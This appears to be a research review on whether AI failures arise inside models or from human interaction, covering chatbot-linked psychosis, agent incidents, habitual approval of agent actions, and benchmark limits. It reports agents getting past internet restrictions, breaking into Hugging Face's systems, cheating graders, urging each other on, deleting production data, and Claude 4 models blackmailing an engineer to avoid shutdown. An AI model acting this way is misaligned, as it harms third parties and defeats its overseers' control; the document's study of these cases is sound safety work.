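The rates are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of human raters' on the four-level severity scale more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak check on such a rare category. If Claude had wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up most of the 0.076%. On the other hand, the researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they would have missed people who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it.

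The study also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the users' condition. Distortion was more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation. About one conversation in 300 involved severe vulnerability. Vulnerable people may be easier to mislead, may bring more distorted beliefs to the conversation, or both. In the rated conversations, potential for distortion rose during 2025, particularly after May, but the researchers couldn't tell whether new models, new users or greater openness explained the rise.

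### What psychiatrists have seen

Unlike chat logs, medical records can usually show whether a person was ill. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with delusions involving AI and searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that psychosis linked to AI was rare overall and most common in people having their first psychotic episode. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these people made up 61% of the cases.

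That percentage doesn't show that chatbots caused the episodes, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, whether or not they use a chatbot. The result may mean that people are most suggestible when their beliefs are just beginning to change. It could also reflect who uses chatbots most, or how often doctors ask new patients about them.

A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, more than 180 notes mentioned chatbots, and the researchers identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The harm was mainly worsened delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The number of cases increased over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the team's leader, told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that part of the increase was probably due to greater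 awareness among staff. He also expects that many cases never reached the notes. The study can't establish how common the harm is, and Østergaard has called for more research on whether chatbots cause it.

Individual cases can at least show whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and started treatment when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have started his illness, though it might have made recovery harder. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical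 advice. Shah and Morrin consider the chatbot one of several interacting factors and drugs a more important cause.

Torres had no history of mental illness, so his case is better evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a new delusion. But he took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and ketamine can itself cause symptoms of psychosis. The chatbot could have affected him through its arguments, the drug or both.

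Technology has also featured in delusions for a long time. In 1919, a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had similar delusions about radio and television. This history is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot can respond to each new version of the belief, which those machines couldn't do.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the clinical evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose one such mechanism, in which the user's vulnerability and heavy use combine with the model's sycophancy and hallucinations.

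If that is right, a chatbot may have contributed to a patient's illness even if the patient was already vulnerable. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a user who starts out 80% sure of a falsehood still needs eight net confirmations to reach 99%, compared with twelve for someone who starts undecided. Psychosis involves much more than a high starting probability, and some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who didn't use one, or whose chatbot didn't agree with them.

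## What do the failures of autonomous agents show?

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools and little human input. Someone chatting with a model reads its replies, but someone who gives an agent a task may read nothing until the work is done. Agents are therefore a natural test of the interaction view, because a person's trust in a step can't have caused an error if nobody read that step.

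Suppose the café owner gives an agent access to email and asks it to get out of the espresso machine lease. The agent reads clause 9, misses clause 14 and sends the cancellation notice itself. The owner never sees the wrong answer, so they can't accept or reject it. The misreading is an internal failure. But the owner trusted the agent in advance by letting it send email without showing them a draft first.

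### Told to post in one place

In July 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had worked on NanoGPT, a public project for training small language models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the agent had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the project's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The agent followed the project's instructions, spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, and posted to GitHub.

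The instruction was clear, and OpenAI had not given permission for outside access. The agent wrongly put the project's instructions above the ones it had received. It also skipped the step of asking the user. An engineer's essay, *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, points out that OpenAI's published rules already told models to ask before an irreversible action, and that the company's evaluations had missed this failure.

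Earlier models were less persistent, and gave up on posting publicly when they found no way past the restrictions. If the set-up was otherwise the same, the difference in outcome came from the model. The older models may have misread their instructions in the same way, but the mistake only did harm when a more capable model made it.

### Eleven days in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much more serious case. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

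The agents were instructed to find a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

Stuck agents inferred that they could look for answers elsewhere, including on other companies' systems. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the further intrusion didn't improve their scores. The agents also had some awareness of the limits. One wrote in its chain of thought, "This is arguably unauthorized", then argued that the goal was to find the solution.

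OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had given them access to an internal service for installing software. It had not permitted them to use the internet freely or enter anyone else's systems.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. The tests resumed, and agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July. A security alert on 19 July led to the agents' discovery.

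Misplaced trust in the agents' reasoning can't explain what they did in those eleven days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the intrusion. Training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the run then reinforced them. This would be an internal failure with a human cause, like the guessing that accuracy scores encourage.

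The agents also influenced each other. One recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This exchange shows that one model's output can push another further from its task. It resembles the loops between users and chatbots, but it isn't an interaction failure as defined here, because that requires a person.

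### Who gave the agent the keys?

The opposing reading is that people set impossible tasks, left the agents a way onto the internet and failed to follow up on the first warnings. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that in their reports the two companies, which both had such incidents, put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

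That explains how the agents got the opportunity better than it explains how they used it. They should not have needed to be told not to break into another company's systems, which Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the job.

Everyday instructions leave more room for disagreement about where a failure came from. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and it tried to delete branches from the shared copy, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. The users' wording was ambiguous, but the agent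 could have asked what they meant. These cases resemble that of the owner who pasted in one page of the lease, except that the agent acted on its guess.

Permissions can matter more than wording. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro was told to fix a bug in December 2025 and inferred that it should delete the software environment and build a new one. Because Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, it could proceed without the usual sign-off from two people, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Kiro made the bad inference, but with ordinary access it would have needed a second person's agreement to act on it.

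In another of their cases, an agent on a routine task deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent's access key was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. Nobody could have reviewed the agent's work in that time, so the only useful human decisions came before the agent started.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes in 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, leaking or endangering files. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the surrounding software in 218 and the user's review in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically. The counts overlap because the reports had 1.7 causes on average.

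The order of the three causes may not mean much. Most of the reports were GitHub issues, where people report software problems, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet been shown to cause harm. People who approved a command without reading it also have little reason to say so in public. The overlap between the causes is more informative, because it suggests that failures often have more than one cause.

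Some failures come from the software around the model rather than from the model or the user. In 28 reports, this software dropped the user's explicit instruction when it shortened a long session to fit the model's limits. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has.

### Do people read what they approve?

Many agents ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% of the commands were bad.

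Anthropic therefore ran a better test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The danger was visible in the text, since an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

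The testers had no files of their own at risk, so people may be more careful in real work. Testers who click fastest may also reach 50 requests soonest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the requests with its automated checker. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

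A small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If every action has an independent probability *p* of doing harm, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of harmful actions, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% risk of causing harm, an agent that takes 200 actions unchecked has an 18% chance of causing harm at least once. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions lowers that chance only to 16%, while one who catches 90% lowers it to 2%. The 0.1% figure is invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but the example shows that a reviewer who clicks "approve" out of habit may barely reduce the risk.

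People do seem to examine larger pieces of work more closely. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

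Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the same period. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also need fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

Experience may also change how people supervise agents. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some users had apparently stopped approving each step and begun watching for trouble instead. Watching can catch a slow mistake, but it would not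 have saved PocketOS's database.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this decline is built into the way agents work. A user has to pursue a goal while also judging whether each action is safe, and the agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can follow. People tire of repeated requests and begin to approve them by habit. They also do less of the underlying work and lose the skills needed to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues' summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", restates Bainbridge's irony.

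Training could create a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, models will learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next review even weaker.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Anthropic's test with planted commands supports its claim about habitual approval. The evidence for lost skills is less direct, since it includes studies of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and people who used a chatbot to write essays. Supervising an agent may not have the same effect as using AI to do a task. The training loop is a hypothesis, though the GPT-4o update shows that developers can reward the wrong kind of approval.

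Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can judge a search result before using it but must authorise an agent's actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence that people do adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the suggestion that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary, because training on preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired people.

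Even if this argument is entirely right, the failures could still come from inside the system, because the agent has to propose a dangerous command before a tired person can fail to catch it.

### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues attribute failures more to how people deploy agents. They searched two public databases and selected 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 453 of them, which they call low-autonomy, the user took part in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several.

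| Stage | Failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear whether or for whom an AI is acting | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | User can't easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
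| | No time to step in | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop it or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No way to repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Old permissions spread to new tasks | 44 | 28 |
| | User becomes dependent | 54 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the deployment as well as the model, and that the same model could fail differently on the same task in a different set-up. The Kiro and PocketOS cases make this plausible. But the incidents include no controlled comparisons of one model in two set-ups, and the high-autonomy cases mostly involve newer systems, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

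The collection also can't show how often failures come from interaction, because the researchers included only cases in which the harm arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They also define "interaction failure" more broadly than this report does. For example, they count ChatGPT's invention of Guardian articles as a failure to make clear where information came from. It was also a hallucination, and the model might have produced it whatever the user believed.

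### Trust given in advance

When nobody reads an agent's steps, trust in those steps can't be the source of its errors. But news reports of these incidents can't show whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the first wrong inference, because they don't let anyone rerun the agent with a different instruction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public records usually lack the chain of thought and other sensitive details that would help to identify causes. Some incidents don't become public until outsiders find them. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites only after researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

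Closer review might still have missed some of the incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, includes five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

Trusting an agent in advance also differs from trusting an answer. A reader can check an answer for a missing clause or a weak argument, but someone delegating a task has only the agent's record and a guess about how bad a mistake would be. If leaving the agent alone saves the café owner £20 of work, and an invalid notice would cost £400, delegation pays on average only if the chance of that mistake is below 5% (20/400). The same agent might therefore be reliable enough to sort the owner's email but not to cancel a lease.

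A bad result therefore doesn't prove that the owner trusted the agent too much. If the true risk was 1%, delegating was reasonable even though it went wrong. If the risk was 20%, the owner relied on the agent too much, even if the agent happened to read clause 14.

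## How can a test tell the two kinds of failure apart?

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know why café owners keep sending invalid cancellation notices. The saved chats may not show the cause, but the company can rerun the same exchange with one thing changed, such as the model, the owner or the order in which the clauses arrive. If the result changes, it depended on that thing.

The company has to repeat this many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model misses clause 14 in 30% of runs after a neutral question and 50% after a loaded one. With ten runs of each, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 21 points in either direction, which is about as large as the true 20-point gap. With 200 runs of each, chance typically moves it by about 5 points.

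### Changing one thing at a time

| What changes | What stays the same | If the result changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | People and questions | The choice of model matters to these people | Something other than the difference between these models limits the result |
| The user | Model and task | How people ask or respond matters | The model does about equally well with everyone tested |
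| When the facts arrive | Model and facts | The failure depends on the exchange | A model that also fails with all the facts at once has an internal failure |
| A person replaces a simulated user | Model and task | The simulation leaves out something important | The simulation is good enough for that measure |
| The label "AI" | The answer | People react to the source | People react to the content |
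| The explanation | The answer | The model's text affects what people accept | The answer alone was enough |

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) varied the model by randomly assigning people to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. People used the chatbot to help them answer multiple-choice questions, drawn from a set of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points if people went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first tried the question themselves.

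The choice of model therefore mattered, but much less than it would seem from testing the models alone. People sometimes gave the models only part of the question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes.

Changing the user can also make a large difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play customers asking a GPT-4o shopping agent for help with tasks such as returning an order. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task.

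Although the outcome depended on who was asking, an agent that serves some customers worse because of how they write has a defect, and its developers could work on it. The result therefore doesn't show that the second group of customers was at fault. The groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Changing when the facts arrive has a similar complication. Laban and colleagues' models got lost even though no person had made a mistake.

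This comparison also needs a fair test of the model alone. Chang and colleagues first made the models reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, and the scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 points on average. When the models could answer in their own words, the average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent effect of adding a user had come from the unrealistic single-letter format.

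Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed answers from 667 people in the same project. They found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, whose accuracy they put at 71%. But Chang and colleagues found that on mathematics, people with GPT-4o did worse than the model did when it answered in free text. The results probably differ because the two analyses measured the model's own ability differently. This also casts some doubt on Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone, since a model may solve more questions when it has room to reason.

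Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with older experiments in which people read a fixed AI recommendation and couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They credit conversation for the difference, which is plausible, but the older experiments also used different tasks and a different kind of AI. To show that conversation was responsible, a study would have to change only whether people could reply.

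Changing only the label or explanation comes closest to isolating the user's part, because the answer stays the same. When Glickman and Sharot told people that another person's answers came from an AI, people changed their own answers more often, which the model can't have caused. An explanation is harder to classify because the model wrote it and the user believed it. Jones and colleagues' results with one-line hints suggested that an explanation can also matter more than the label.

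Averaging over questions can also hide a label's effect. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) had language models play people deciding whether to rely on an agent's answer or look it up. Each of 90 questions appeared with five labels for the agent's speciality, such as mathematics or law. For one model, Mistral Small, the mathematics and law labels produced almost the same average reliance on confidently worded answers. But reliance was 13.3 points higher when the label matched the subject of the question. The averages hid this because a mathematics label raised reliance only on mathematics questions.

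### Can a program stand in for the user?

Wang and Hu compared these simulated users with 50 real people from an earlier experiment. The best simulation's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. For example, when an answer about law began confidently, people relied on it 83% of the time, while users simulated by Mistral Small did so 33% of the time. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger commercial models might do better.

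Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also tested commercial models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They kept the customer-service agent and its 165 tasks the same and changed only the customer, using 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people.

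Simulations can also make an agent look worse than it is. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models couldn't follow the instructions for their role.

An agent's measured failure rate also depends heavily on who or what judges success. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of those customers may have been wrong, since a person can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order.

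Even the choice of model to simulate the customer changes the agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and found that it succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They also report that simulations underestimate success on the hardest tasks. The agent had failed these tasks in all five simulated runs but succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because the researchers used those same five runs to decide which tasks were hardest. If the agent fails a task five times partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better next time, whoever the customer is.

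*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results from comparing simulated users with people in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When the simulated users had profiles describing a person's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with human ratings. Correlation measures whether the ratings rise and fall together, so a simulation could be useful for ranking assistants and still rate them all too highly.

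Tests with simulated users are most convincing when they show that a failure can happen without a human mistake, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation of delusional spirals. Researchers still need to study real people to find out how often such a failure happens.

### How much of the error is the user's?

A company that has measured both the model and its users will probably want to know how much of the problem each causes. The rate of adopted errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its wrong answers that users accept.

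Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of questions and users accept 80% of its wrong answers. Developers can cut the model's error rate to 5%, and better design or training can cut acceptance to 40%. These invented figures give four possible rates of adopted error:

| | Users accept 80% of wrong answers | Users accept 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong on 20% of questions | 16% | 8% |
| Model wrong on 5% | 4% | 2% |

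Making both improvements lowers adopted error from 16% to 2%. If the company improves the model first, the rate falls by 12 points, and changing users' behaviour then lowers it by 2 more. If the company changes users' behaviour first, the rate falls by 8 points, and improving the model then lowers it by 6 more. The users' share of the improvement is therefore 2 points or 8, depending only on which change came first.

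The company could average the two orders, which gives 9 points to the model and 5 to the users, but averaging is only a convention. It could also use ratios, since the better model divides adopted error by four and the more careful users divide it by two in either order. The ratios describe the effects well, but they don't show how many of the people who avoided an error did so because of the model.

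Even the ratios stop working once rejected right answers count. Take questions with only two possible answers, such as whether the owner can cancel the lease, so that anyone who rejects a right answer ends up wrong. The total error is then

P(final answer is wrong) = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

where *m* is the chance that the model is wrong, *a* is the chance that the user accepts a wrong answer, and *r* is the chance that the user rejects a right one. Suppose that a warning makes users accept 40% of wrong answers instead of 80%, but also makes them reject 10% of right answers instead of 5%.

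| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong on 20% of questions | 20% | 16% |
| Model wrong on 5% | 8.75% | 11.5% |

The warning prevents errors with the worse model but causes them with the better one. With these numbers, it helps only if the model is wrong on more than 11% of questions. If the company tested only one of the models, it would get a clear result that was wrong for the other.

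### Bricks and mortar

In a 1974 paper, republished as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument that causes can each be assigned a share of a result only when they work independently. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their shares by counting the bricks each of them laid. But if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who built more of the wall by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

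Lewontin criticised attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. Researchers had tried to avoid the problem by using the analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variation in a population is associated with each factor. Lewontin objected that this is different from measuring how much of the trait comes from each factor, and that the result holds only for the population studied.

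Likewise, if every café owner in a chatbot study uses the same model, differences between models explain none of the variation in who sends an invalid notice, however bad that model is. If nearly all the owners believe whatever they read, differences between owners explain very little, though teaching them to check might prevent most invalid notices. Lewontin also showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total. If a company gave everyone the same model, outcomes might vary more than before, provided that model was the one most sensitive to how people phrase questions.

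Lewontin argues that researchers instead need the outcome for every combination of causes, which geneticists call a norm of reaction. The tables above are small examples. The analysis of variance shows how the causes work only in the special case where their effects simply add together, so that a warning would save the same number of points with any model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffolding, and scored 60,112 answers. The kind of scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in the scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but scaffolding had large effects on some models. One kind splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the results. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama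 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions. The average change across models was 0.4 points.

Some of these changes in measured sycophancy may come from the test itself. Splitting the question usually removed its multiple-choice options from the parts, and in a separate experiment models scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy when they answered without options. However, that experiment also used a different scoring method for each format. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

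Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor behind it. Similarly, a study that swaps two models may establish that the choice of model matters without showing why one does better. The reason could be its size, its training data or its tendency to ask questions. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) agrees with Lewontin that neither cause deserves particular credit in a single case, but argues that one may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population. It also argues that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this.

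Several questions can still be answered. Lewontin distinguished dividing up causes that work together from deciding between alternative explanations, such as whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene. Whether the model misses clause 14 when given the full lease and a neutral question is the second kind of question, and running the test enough times will settle it. A company can also ask what would happen if it changed one thing and left the rest alone. In the first example, a better model would prevent 12 points of error today, and better habits would prevent 8. Both figures are true, and they don't need to add up to 14.

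### Is testing the model alone a mistake?

The most direct attack on the usual method comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a finished product as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding and C is the context, which includes the users, the task and whoever supervises the system. They imagine two medical products with the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows its first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history, allergies and current medication before it recommends anything. The products behave differently, and no test of the model alone could reveal which was which.

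They conclude from this that researchers should match each claim to the evidence for it. They distinguish evidence about a model's training, its replies to fixed questions, whole conversations, and a product in use. Most benchmarks score replies to fixed questions, but developers often cite the results as if they described the product in use.

Vishwarupe and colleagues studied what benchmarks measure by having two trained coders examine 16 of them, including TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena and MMLU-Pro. The coders gave each one 0, 1 or 2 on eight qualities, such as whether it tests how a model handles an unclear request. All 16 got 0 for testing whether the model helps users check its answers. TruthfulQA, for instance, scores whether an answer is true but not whether a reader could tell that it is true. Only one benchmark scored above 0 for testing whether users can steer how the model reaches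 its answer.

Using conversations with real users doesn't automatically fix this. Chatbot Arena lets people talk to models over several turns and got some credit for it. Arena-Hard takes its questions from Chatbot Arena but scores single replies, and it got almost no credit. The four benchmarks designed around interaction also mostly test different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

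The coders agreed on 120 of their 128 ratings, and when they disagreed, doubtful cases usually got the lower score. The paper calls this rule conservative, but it deserves some suspicion because low scores favour the paper's thesis that benchmarks neglect interaction. The rule made little difference to the main result. The coders disagreed only once about help with checking, over a benchmark called HELM, so 15 of the 16 benchmarks would still score zero even if HELM had received the higher score. A bigger limit is that the researchers chose the benchmarks themselves, and a benchmark outside their sample may well test for help with checking.

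Their experiment asked whether scaffolding can supply what the benchmarks ignore. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each of four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set was an ordinary chatbot prompt. The others told the model to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer by stating its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify them. Two coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received then scored the transcripts. The table shows average scores for help with checking, out of 2, on the questions that left out important details:

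| Model | Ordinary prompt | Ask for details | Propose a plan | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help with checking raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best with the ordinary prompt, though the differences between its results with each prompt could be due to chance. A company that tested the instruction on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o would therefore lose the benefit even if it kept the same prompt.

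These results are rough because each number is based on 12 transcripts. GPT-4o's result is also slightly puzzling, because the paper includes a sample conversation, separate from the experiment, in which GPT-4o follows the same kind of instruction perfectly and scores a 2. Its failure to respond to the instruction in the experiment may therefore depend on the exact prompt or question.

More importantly, no users took part, so the coders could judge only whether a reply contained material for checking, not whether anyone would check it. In Xu and colleagues' skin-cancer study, written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, so a reply could get the top score in this experiment and still mislead its reader. The experiment varied M and S in the formula but provided no evidence about users, who belong to C.

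Vishwarupe and colleagues also claim that their results show a gap that "cannot be closed at the model level", but the evidence at least partly suggests otherwise. All three models received the same instruction, so the difference in the results came from the models. A developer could presumably train a model to respond as Claude did, or to help users check without an instruction.

A test of the model also isn't always "an upper bound" on how well the whole product can do, although the paper says it is. The owner who reads the lease and finds clause 14 ends up with a better answer than the model gave. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people working alone were 55.5% accurate and Llama 3.1 8B was 39% accurate, yet people who used Llama improved by about 16 points.

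The formula is hard to dispute, since knowing only one of the three things that behaviour depends on isn't generally enough to predict it. But this also applies to a study of users with a single model, and the formula doesn't show how much each thing matters. If scaffolding and context made little difference, tests of the model would predict the product's behaviour very well. For their questions, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45 between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it. Because of sampling noise, even perfect agreement would have given only about 0.9. Testing the model was therefore informative, but a poor substitute for observing people using it.

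The argument by Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore limits what anyone may conclude from testing a model alone. A fixed question is still the right way to look for an internal failure, and they agree that tests of a model remain useful for what they measure. They also propose that researchers report which scaffolding and users their evidence covers, and write "not measured" where they have no evidence.

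## Which works better, changing the model or changing its use?

If café owners who use a company's chatbot keep sending invalid cancellation notices, the company can act before settling who is to blame. It can retrain the model, change what the product does with the model's answers, or get the owners to check them. Trying each repair shows whether that change reduces the number of invalid notices, but shows less about how the problem began.

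### What does a successful repair prove?

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios where an engineer was about to shut them down, and the models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Blackmail might have been a side effect of training in other skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so the model relied on what it had learned from predicting text.

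They favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model used tools on its own. They suspect that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI from science fiction. So they trained a model on invented stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

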